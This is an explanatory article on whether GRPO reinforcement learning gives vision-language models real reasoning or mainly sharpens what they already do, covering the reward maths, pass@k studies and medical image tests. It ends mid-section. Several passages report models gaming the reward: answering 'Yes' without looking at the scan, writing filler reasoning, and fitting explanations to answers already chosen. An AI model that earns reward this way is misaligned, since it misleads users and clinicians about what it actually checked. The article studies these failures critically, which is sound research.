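# Does reinforcement learning with GRPO teach vision-language models to reason, or mainly sharpen pattern matching?

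## The question, the models and how GRPO trains them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. Given a picture and a question, it writes an answer, often after written reasoning called a chain of thought. Since early 2025, many groups have trained such models further with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, and training makes the better answers more likely. An answer usually counts as better if its final result matches a stored one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a simple rule can check the answer.

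Benchmark scores usually rise after GRPO training, but researchers disagree about what the rise means. The model may have learned to reason from the image through a series of inferences to an answer. It may only have become more reliable at what it could already do. Or it may have found ways to get the right answer that bypass the image, the written reasoning, or both. Any of these would raise the score, so we can't tell from the score alone which one happened.

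### From pixels to an answer

Most of the models in this debate share one design. One example is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, the starting point for many of the GRPO experiments. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. A small network called the merger then compresses the vectors of each block of four neighbouring patches into one, of the same length as the vectors that stand for pieces of text. These vectors are tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. The third part is the language model itself. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), an image token sits in the model's context like the embedding of any other token.

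An image of 896 by 896 pixels makes a grid of 4,096 patches, which Qwen2.5-VL's merger would turn into 1,024 tokens. Google's Gemma 3 pools the same patches into 256 tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). If this compression loses a small detail, such as a hairline fracture or a tiny label, later reasoning cannot recover it.

The language model then generates its response one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image tokens, the question and everything it has generated so far. It samples one token from these probabilities and appends it to the response. It generates both the chain of thought and the answer this way, and the answer is the last few tokens.

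*Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) cites the question "Is there gastric fullness?" from VQA-RAD, a collection of questions about radiology images. A VLM might write that the image is an abdominal CT scan and that the stomach looks distended, then answer "Yes". A geometry problem might involve finding the angle at B in a diagram of a triangle ABC, with AB and AC marked as equal and an angle of 40° at A. The model should read the marks off the diagram, infer that the other two angles are equal, compute (180 − 40)/2 and answer 70.

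In both cases the final tokens can draw on the image, the wording of the question and the written steps. Nothing in the architecture makes the answer depend on the steps. The "Yes" may come straight from the scan, or from a learned tendency to say yes whenever a question names a finding. A correct "Yes" proves less than a correct 70, because a model that always says "Yes" gets half of a balanced yes/no set right, while a model is unlikely to guess 70 by chance. Even a correct 70 is little evidence that the model used the diagram if the text of the problem repeats the numbers.

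### One step of GRPO

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on a language model for mathematics. The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well a response will score, and compares the actual score with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each response's score with those of the others in its group.

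A step starts with a question $q$, which for a VLM is an image and some text. The current model generates $G$ responses, $o_1, \dots, o_G$. DeepSeek used 64 responses per question for its mathematics model, while experiments on small VLMs have used six or eight.

Next, a rule scores each response. The pattern that most VLM work copied comes from DeepSeek's next paper on the subject, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025): one reward for a correct final answer and another, of equal weight, for putting the reasoning between designated tags. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MedVLM-R1*, adapted this to multiple-choice questions about scans. A response earns one point for format if each of the four required tags appears exactly once and nothing stands outside them. It earns another point if the answer is the correct letter and nothing else, or half a point if the letter is right but extra words follow it. No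 part of the score depends on the content of the reasoning. *Med-R1* (2025) uses the same two kinds of reward, while Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VL-Rethinker*, give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. (Some later recipes also reward things beyond correctness, such as the quality of an image description.)

The third operation turns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ into advantages:

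$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ is positive if response $i$ did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale.

Finally the procedure adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to increase this quantity:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{|o_1|}+\dots+\frac{S_G}{|o_G|}\right)\right]$$

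$$S_i=\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-1$$

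Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and sampled groups, $|o_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, $o_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, and $S_i$ is the sum of the contributions of all its tokens. The probability a model assigns to that token, given the question and the preceding tokens $o_{i,<t}$, is written $\pi$. The subscripts on $\pi$ distinguish the model in training ($\pi_\theta$), the one that generated the responses ($\pi_{\text{old}}$) and a fixed reference ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$), usually the model before reinforcement learning.

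The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how much more likely the token has become since the response was sampled, and the clip limits how far one batch can push it. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good response beyond 1.2 times its old value doesn't improve the objective further, and neither does lowering the probability of a token in a bad response below 0.8 times its old value. The last term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model. $D_{i,t}$ is zero where the two models agree about a token and positive where they don't, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. DeepSeek set $\beta$ at 0.04 for its mathematics model and at 0.001 for R1. Other groups have dropped the term, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) did so to encourage exploration. A stronger penalty leaves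 the model less room to depart from its base model, so the choice of $\beta$ bears on whether GRPO teaches reasoning or mainly sharpens pattern matching.

### Two right answers out of eight

Suppose the model answers the stomach question eight times and gets it right twice. If only correctness is rewarded, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 6}/8 \approx 0.433$. Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If all eight responses also get a point for format, every reward and the mean rise by one and the advantages stay the same, so the format reward affects training only while some responses still break the format.

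Every token in a correct response receives the +1.73. If one of the two correct responses begins by calling the CT scan a chest X-ray, "chest X-ray" gets the same credit as "Yes". If an incorrect response describes the stomach accurately before drawing the wrong conclusion, the accurate description gets −0.58.

It would be too quick to conclude that GRPO teaches falsehoods. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the update on one question is

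$$g=\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+-\bar{s}_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $k$ is the number of correct responses, $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the correct responses more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the incorrect ones. (They set aside the clip and the KL penalty.) A false phrase that turns up equally often on both sides will more or less cancel. What survives is whatever tells right responses from wrong ones. If careful reading of the scan does that, GRPO reinforces careful reading; if a bias towards "Yes" does, it reinforces the bias.

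In *Vision-G1*, Zha, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM on 46 datasets. They noticed that on difficult questions the intermediate steps were usually wrong even when the rule marked the response correct. They report no count, but the observation led them to keep only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time.

When all eight responses are right, or all eight wrong, $\sigma$ is zero and the question provides no learning signal. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For a geometry problem that the model solves one time in twenty, about two-thirds of groups of eight provide no signal. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Perception Before Reasoning* that only the KL penalty then remains, pulling the model back towards the reference. Wang and colleagues found that during training of a VLM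 with 72 billion parameters, the share of questions that provided a signal fell from about 40% to below 20%. A problem the model never solves never provides a signal, which is the starting point for the argument that GRPO cannot take a model beyond the limits of its base model.

On yes/no questions, by contrast, a model that guesses splits its answers about evenly. Fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight then have identical rewards and give no training signal, and $\sigma$ is close to its maximum, so guessing produces nearly the strongest signal possible. The effect of lucky guesses should average out over many questions, but regularities in the answer key won't. If most of the findings named in the training questions are present, "Yes" is a good policy, and GRPO will train the model to follow it without using the scans.

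### How the claim of learned reasoning arose

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 to save memory and computation. A trained reward model scored the responses, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model reached 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, DeepSeek took a large base language model, skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT, in which a model imitates given answers or written reasoning) and applied GRPO with the two rule-based rewards. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Partway through training, the model interrupted its solution to an algebra problem with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek took this as a sign that a model with the right incentives works out reasoning strategies by itself.

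Researchers soon looked for the same signs in small VLMs. Pan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 600 questions about MRI scans and raised its average accuracy across MRI, CT and X-ray from 55.11% to 78.22%. They described the reasoning as emergent but reported flaws in it. Some correct answers followed a single uninformative sentence. Some explanations looked as if the model had fitted them to an answer it had already chosen. In other cases the reasoning supported a different option from the one the model chose. This is a failure of answer consistency, which means agreement between the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer.

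A month later, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) announced the first full replication in a VLM in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*. Their model's responses grew longer during training, and it began to interrupt itself with phrases like "But wait! I can think of something else." Its score on CV-Bench, a test of spatial relations, counting, depth and distance, rose from 31.38% to 59.47%.

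A good part of the 28-point gain seems to come from learning to answer in the required form. The depth questions ask which of two objects is closer, so guessing would score about 50%, but the base model scored 0.16%. It was almost certainly failing to give usable answers, and Zhou and colleagues mention that it tended to produce HTML code at first. After GRPO, its depth score was 54.16%, slightly better than guessing. Plain SFT on the same dataset reached 57.84% overall.

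The same paper contains a result that conflicts with its title. When Zhou and colleagues applied GRPO to a version of the model already trained with SFT, accuracy rose from 55.64% to 66.03%, but the model's reasoning became filler. When asked whether a box or a desk was nearer, the model wrote that it would measure the distance from the camera to each object, and then just answered "box".

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested the base model from which DeepSeek had started and found self-reflection there before any reinforcement learning. They also traced some of the growth in response length to the factor $1/|o_i|$ in the objective, which reduces the penalty per token for longer wrong responses. With an advantage of −0.58, the penalty is 0.0058 per token for a wrong response of 100 tokens and 0.00058 for one of 1,000 tokens. Their corrected version,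 Dr. GRPO, removes this factor and the division by the standard deviation.

In *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025), a team based at Shanghai Jiao Tong University sampled 16 responses to each question in a visual mathematics benchmark and searched them for phrases such as "re-check". Qwen2.5-VL already produced these phrases before GRPO. In one model derived from it and trained with GRPO, their frequency roughly doubled, from 6.07 to 11.98, while the accuracy of the responses containing them fell from 20.17% to 18.68%. The team suggested that the aha moment may be "a mirage". The drop in accuracy is only limited evidence against re-checking, since a model may re-check mostly when a problem is hard, and may have begun to do so on harder ones after training. But it does show that the phrases are not a reliable measure of skill. Wang and colleagues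 found that VLMs seldom develop longer reasoning or self-correction under ordinary GRPO, so they appended a prompt to rethink to the end of some responses during training.

Training recipes have since become more elaborate. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes SFT on long chains of thought, then distillation from stronger models, then reinforcement learning with SAPO rather than GRPO. A model trained this way already produces long reasoning before reinforcement learning starts, so the presence of long reasoning alone can't show what reinforcement learning added.

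### Four claims in place of one

"Genuine reasoning" is too vague to test. It bundles together at least four claims that experiments can check separately:

1. The trained model solves problems that the base model, meaning the model before the reinforcement learning in question, could not solve.
2. Its answers depend on what the image shows (visual grounding).
3. Its answers depend on the written steps (step dependence).
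4. The skill carries over to tasks, images or conditions that differ from those in training.

Each claim needs its own experiment. For the first, researchers sample the base model many times and check whether it ever answers correctly. For the second, they blank or swap the image. For the third, they alter the written steps. For the fourth, they test the model on material unlike its training data, which is called an out-of-distribution test.

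A model can pass any of these and fail another, because its answer can come from several sources. Suppose a VLM notices the distended stomach, decides on "Yes" and then writes an explanation to match. Its answer depends on the image but not on the steps. Now suppose that, in the geometry problem, it writes that the angle at A is 50° when the diagram shows 40°, and correctly derives 65 from that. The answer follows from the steps but doesn't match the diagram. If the problem's text states the angle and the equal sides, the model can reason correctly without using the diagram. The Qwen Team thought this likely enough that, for Qwen3-VL's SFT data, it discarded every visual mathematics problem that another of its models could solve without the image.

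Transfer can mislead in the same way. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of eight existing systems on 2,548 yes/no questions, not an experiment on GRPO. One multimodal model answered "Yes" whatever the image. A language model that received only the question scored 55.3%, ahead of two systems that also received the radiograph, and it scored 91.8% on the part of the set where every finding was present. A habit of answering "Yes" would carry over from one such set to another, so it would pass the fourth test but fail the second.

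The sceptics' phrase, "pattern matching", is no more precise than "reasoning". Sometimes it means sharpening, in which training moves probability towards answers the base model could already produce, without adding new ones. A model that used to solve the triangle in two attempts out of eight and now solves it in all eight has been sharpened. It fails the first test and may pass the other three, and a user who asks only once is better off. At other times "pattern matching" means a shortcut, in which the model earns the reward without using the image or the reasoning as intended. For example, it may say yes to every named finding, which does harm when a patient doesn't have the finding.

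GRPO can also sharpen a shortcut, since sharpening concerns where a behaviour came from and a shortcut concerns what the behaviour relies on. If the base model already leaned towards "Yes", GRPO can sharpen that tendency, and the training curve will look the same as it would for a model that was getting better at finding the stomach. Telling the two models apart requires keeping the question the same and changing the scan.

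## What theory predicts and what repeated sampling shows

### The ceiling argument

A short derivation counts against the claim that GRPO lets a model solve problems its base model could not. Take a single question, and suppose training reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. The trained model then has the response probabilities $\pi(o)$ that maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_o \pi(o)\,r(o)-\beta\sum_o \pi(o)\log\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}$$

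Here $r(o)$ is the reward for response $o$, while $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ mean the same as in the GRPO objective. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(o)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_o \pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(o)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r(o)$ turns the objective into

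$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_o \pi(o)\log\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi^*(o)}$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

At this optimum, each response's probability is its base-model probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. A response with probability zero therefore stays at zero. Two correct responses also keep the same ratio of probabilities. If the base model finds the angle in a triangle by one valid route nine times as often as by another, the trained model does too.

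When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a success rate of $p$ becomes

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 7.39, and a success rate of 0.10 rises to 0.739/(0.739 + 0.9), or about 0.45. The whole gain is sharpening, because the model could already produce every response it now gives.

### What the ceiling leaves open

Taken literally, the argument rules out almost nothing, because a language model gives every token some positive probability and so no response starts at exactly zero. How far a rare response can rise depends on $\beta$. At 0.5, a success rate of one in a million rises only to about seven in a million. Any $\beta$ below about 0.072 raises it above one in two, and DeepSeek's 0.04 makes the factor about 72 billion. (GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes these factors, but not the form of the argument.) Going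 from one in a million to one in two is still "reweighting", but anyone using the model would say it had learned to solve the problem.

Sampling limits what GRPO can teach in practice, because a group without a right answer provides no signal. With groups of eight, a one-in-a-million success appears about once in 125,000 groups. If a model had to find every hard solution this way, training would be unlikely to teach it solutions that start out this rare.

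But the derivation treats each question separately, while a VLM uses one set of parameters for all of them. Training on easy triangles may change how the model reads the angle marks in hard ones. Suppose a hard problem takes four steps, and the model gets each step right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts on average. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the hard problem about 66% of the time, even if it never found the full solution during training.

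Sharing can also lower success on some questions. When applied to one question at a time, the formula raises every success rate between zero and one, so it predicts that the trained model will beat its base model at any number of attempts. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a version of this result, that idealised training would never lower the success rate on any question if each had its own separate policy. Liu then models a policy as a mixture of strategies that all questions share. Training gives more weight to strategies with high average success, and since the weights add up to one, other strategies get less. If one of those was the only strategy that could solve some question, success on that question falls.

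Liu concludes from this that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve, only trade one kind of success for another. The proof assumes that each strategy solves some questions no other strategy can. It also holds the list of strategies and their success rates fixed, so training in this setup cannot improve a strategy or combine two into a new one. The theorem explains how losses can arise, but it can't show whether real training also creates strategies, because its assumptions exclude that possibility.

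### When guessing earns more than careful reading

The ceiling argument also does not establish which of the base model's behaviours GRPO will favour. For example, the model might generate a group of eight responses to a question about a scan. In four, it guesses from the wording of the question, and three of the guesses are right. In the other four, it works through the scan step by step, and two of the answers are right.

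Five of the eight answers are right, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each right answer gets an advantage of +0.775 and each wrong one −1.291. The advantages sum to 3 × 0.775 − 1.291 = +1.03 for the guesses and 2 × 0.775 − 2 × 1.291 = −1.03 for the careful attempts. The update therefore shifts probability from careful reading to guessing.

In a single group, this could be chance, but the effect accumulates if guesses are right 75% of the time across the training set and careful readings 50%. Careful reading might reach 90% with practice, but GRPO compares only how well the two behaviours currently perform. As guessing becomes more common, the model samples fewer careful attempts, so careful reading has less chance to improve.

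Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a theorem with the opposite message: GRPO makes correct chains of thought more likely even though it rewards only answers. Let $c$ be the share of responses with a correct chain, and let $a$ and $b$ be the chances of a right answer after a correct and an incorrect chain. In large groups, the average advantage of a correct chain is

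$$\frac{(1-c)(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign depends entirely on whether $a$ exceeds $b$, which Wen and colleagues assume. Put careful reading in the place of correct reasoning, and the example has $a$ = 0.5, $b$ = 0.75 and $c$ = 0.5. The average comes out at −0.26 per careful response, the same −1.03 over four.

The assumption usually holds in mathematics, where a sound derivation nearly always ends in the right answer. It is less reliable for images, because a model can misread a scan, reason soundly from that reading and still get the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers, and that GRPO may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

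### Pass@k and the crossing curves

The usual measure of what a model can solve in repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice researchers draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the chance that $k$ samples drawn from the $n$ are all wrong.

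Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of two test questions 20% of the time. After training, it might solve one 90% of the time and never solve the other. Its pass@1 would rise from 0.20 to 0.45, but with 16 attempts per question, the trained model would reach only 0.50, compared with 0.97 for the base model. The base model would overtake the trained model at four attempts.

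Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. In mathematics they compared published GRPO models with their base models. The trained models led at $k$ = 1, and the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, on 2,000 competition-style problems and followed both measures as training went on:

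| Stage of training | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, step 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, step 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on new problems rose by only 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4. With a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$), pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower.

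Yue and colleagues also argued that the trained model's solutions already existed in the base model. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its GRPO version solved 19, all of them among those 23. The base model also assigned the trained model's responses about as much probability as its own more typical ones, although this check covered only two problems. A model trained by distillation, or imitating a stronger model's long solutions, outperformed its base model at every number of samples tested.

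For the visual experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and tested it on MathVista and MathVision, two benchmarks of visual mathematics. They removed multiple-choice questions, which a model can eventually guess correctly. The curves crossed, as they had for text. When the researchers read the responses to the eight hardest problems the models had solved, they found that the model had produced at least one sound chain of thought for seven of them, both before and after training. So the base model's successes after many attempts weren't all luck. But the experiment covered only one VLM, already instruction-tuned, and one geometry training set.

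### Scoring the reasoning, training longer and composing skills

Wen and colleagues objected that pass@k gives credit for right answers with wrong reasoning, so they proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if its chain of thought is also correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter language model to check each chain several times. By ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. That lead mostly disappeared on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on a third with many physics problems.

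These results are hard to reconcile with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who found that the base model produced a sound chain of reasoning for five of six very hard AIME 2024 problems. Six problems is a small sample, but a language model judging long proofs can also make mistakes. For a VLM, the judge would also have to check the steps against the image, since valid logic can start from a misread angle.

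Others replied that the training had been too short or the tasks too familiar. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites ProRL, a project on prolonged reinforcement learning that reported gains beyond the base model on tasks where that model did poorly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. The same paper describes a staged training scheme that took a model to a 100% pass rate on a family of synthetic problems. In the table above, longer training made pass@256 worse, but the base model there was already fairly good at the task, so the results are compatible.

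The strongest evidence against the ceiling comes from experiments on combining skills. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial language with known rules for rewriting strings of symbols and pretrained a small model only on chains of single rule applications. They then trained it with GRPO to reduce a long string to one target symbol within 256 tokens. On hard problems, applying the rules one at a time exceeded that limit, so the model needed shortcuts that merged several rules into one valid move. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems, even with 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts.

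Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every move against the rules, which ruled out lucky answers as the source of these gains. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The starting model rarely solved the over-length problems in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four rising levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a merged rule that the training had neither demonstrated nor required. When they weakened the pretraining so that the model seldom saw several reductions in a row, the merged moves never reliably appeared. The base model must already know the component steps, but the procedure that combines them can be new in practice.

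Other work supports this, though with less control over what the model already knew. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems that join two questions raised accuracy on problems that join three, from 40.27% to 69.39% for a 4B model and from 58.49% to 78.38% for a 30B one. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), a model trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, learned to solve puzzles with more numbers and with structures absent from training. Skills do not always combine this way. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned individual mathematical skills well, often to more than 69% accuracy, but training on greatest common divisors and polynomial roots separately brought no improvement on problems that needed both.

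*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher scores at pass@1 and pass@256 for three families of base models. The training includes guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the model's limit, so some of the new ability may come from the teacher.

### The dispute in late 2026

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested whether the crossings between curves, which both sides had taken as fact, were larger than chance would produce. Yang compared nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with their base models. The curves for all four visibly crossed those of their base models, but only one crossing passed the statistical test. It passed narrowly, and was no longer significant after a correction for running several tests.

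The token limit also affected the results. On one set of 1,000 problems, a 1.5B base model hit an 8,000-token limit in 30.6% of its responses, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, DeepScaleR. Scoring the cut-off responses as wrong made the base model look worse than it was. The same pair showed no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

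On 1,060 fresh competition problems with the longest limit, two 1.5B models fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. One of them, the ProRL model, was 11.4 points ahead of the base at one attempt and 2.1 behind at 128. Two 7B models showed no supported loss. Yang also trained four models with GRPO from a single base and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base near 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a model trained with SFT stayed ahead throughout. Some models therefore do fall behind their base as attempts increase, but not all do, and the gap is smaller than the early plots suggested.

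Yang found that the effect of training varied widely between problems, which the average curves don't show. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Training helped with hard problems on average. The loss at high $k$ came from the 2–3% of problems that the base model sometimes solved and on which the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. Even when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the trained model still failed most of these problems.

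The optimum derived earlier can't produce this split, since it predicts the same result for any two questions with the same initial success rate. Yang uses a version in which training also sharpens the base model's own preferences. Suppose training squares each base probability before applying the reward factor of 7.39, and the one correct answer starts with a probability of 0.109. If all the errors fall on a single wrong answer, the success rate ends at 0.10. If they spread evenly over 50 wrong answers, it ends at 0.85. A highly probable wrong answer can therefore cancel the effect of the reward. In medical images, a common disease that resembles a rare one could be such an answer, though Yang tested only text.

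*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) replaced a small number of the base model's tokens with the choices of the model trained with reinforcement learning. This preserved most of the accuracy gain, and pass@256 was higher than for the trained model. That fits the view that the base model could already carry out most of the solution. But a method that only sharpened the base model's distribution did not consistently reproduce the gain on AIME, so the few replaced tokens seem to carry information that sharpening alone does not provide. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) attributes the improvement to changes in the model's output distribution, and finds that training did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

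Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. They pretrained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits common and others rare, then trained it with GRPO. Pass@k fell when the GRPO data favoured the common digits, but when the data favoured the rare ones, it rose at first and then fell because the network was forgetting the common digits. Their experiments on language models followed a similar pattern. Training on a mix of problems mostly improved performance on easy ones. Training on hard problems did the most to extend what the model could solve, but led to forgetting if it went on too long. This would explain why prolonged training seems to work well on unfamiliar puzzles, where there is little to forget, but poorly on standard mathematics.

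### Narrower reasoning in vision-language models

Among VLMs, the base model can overtake its reinforcement-learned version after only a few attempts. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, CVPR 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several models derived from it by reinforcement learning. Vision-R1, the best of these on mathematics, averaged 49.1% there with one attempt, against 40.1% for the base model. With four attempts, the base model led by 56.5% to 52.8%. On three general benchmarks, Vision-R1 likewise led by 5.3 points with one attempt and trailed by 5.4 with four.

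Their examples suggest why. On geometry problems, the trained model kept setting up equations, while the base model sometimes checked which candidate answer fitted. When counting many objects, the trained model listed them one by one, while the base model sometimes counted by elimination. Tian and colleagues then trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO and compared ten responses to the same question. They measured diversity as the distance between numerical representations of the reasoning. Diversity fell sharply in the first 20 steps, before the model had seen much of the data. The measure may partly reflect wording rather than strategy, since responses with the same format and phrasing also have more similar representations.

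Their remedy, MUPO, sorts 15 responses into three clusters of similar reasoning and computes advantages within each cluster. Correct responses earn a bonus for differing from those in other clusters. The resulting 7B model averaged 51.6% on the mathematics benchmarks with one attempt and 58.8% with four, beating the base model both times. With four attempts, it still trailed the base model on two of the six benchmarks, MathVision and WeMath. The narrowing results at least partly from how ordinary GRPO assigns credit, and a different rule can reduce it.

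### Medical images: perception, fine-tuning and GRPO

Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for medical VLMs in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* They used MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images sorted into classes, with twelve tasks across radiology, microscopy and visible-light photography. They turned each task into a multiple-choice question with the classes as options.

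They compared three models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base, OctoMed as a model with large-scale medical SFT, and QoQ-Med as a medical model trained with reinforcement learning. To test perception on its own, they froze each vision encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output, a method called linear probing. High accuracy means that the encoder's vectors already separate the classes. They then asked the full models for answers. Four of the tasks show how far the two measures can diverge:

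| Task (number of options) | Chance | Linear probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, OctoMed | Answers, QoQ-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (8) | 12.5% | 96.19% | 13.16% | 76.00% | 13.95% |
| Colon tissue (9) | 11.1% | 89.12% | 26.48% | 64.53% | 34.09% |
| Retinal OCT scans (4) | 25.0% | 84.30% | 32.62% | 82.78% | 28.72% |
| Organs in CT, OrganA (11) | 9.1% | 85.27% | 14.39% | 18.66% | 10.91% |

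On blood cells, a probe on the base model's encoder separates the cell types almost perfectly, but the model's own answers are barely better than chance. The comparison slightly favors the probe, because the probe learns from labelled MedMNIST images, while the base model must already know the name of each cell type. Still, the comparison shows that poor vision is not the main obstacle on such tasks. Poor vision is the main obstacle on chest X-rays and retinal photographs, where the base encoder's probe reached only 13.33% and 44.00%, respectively.

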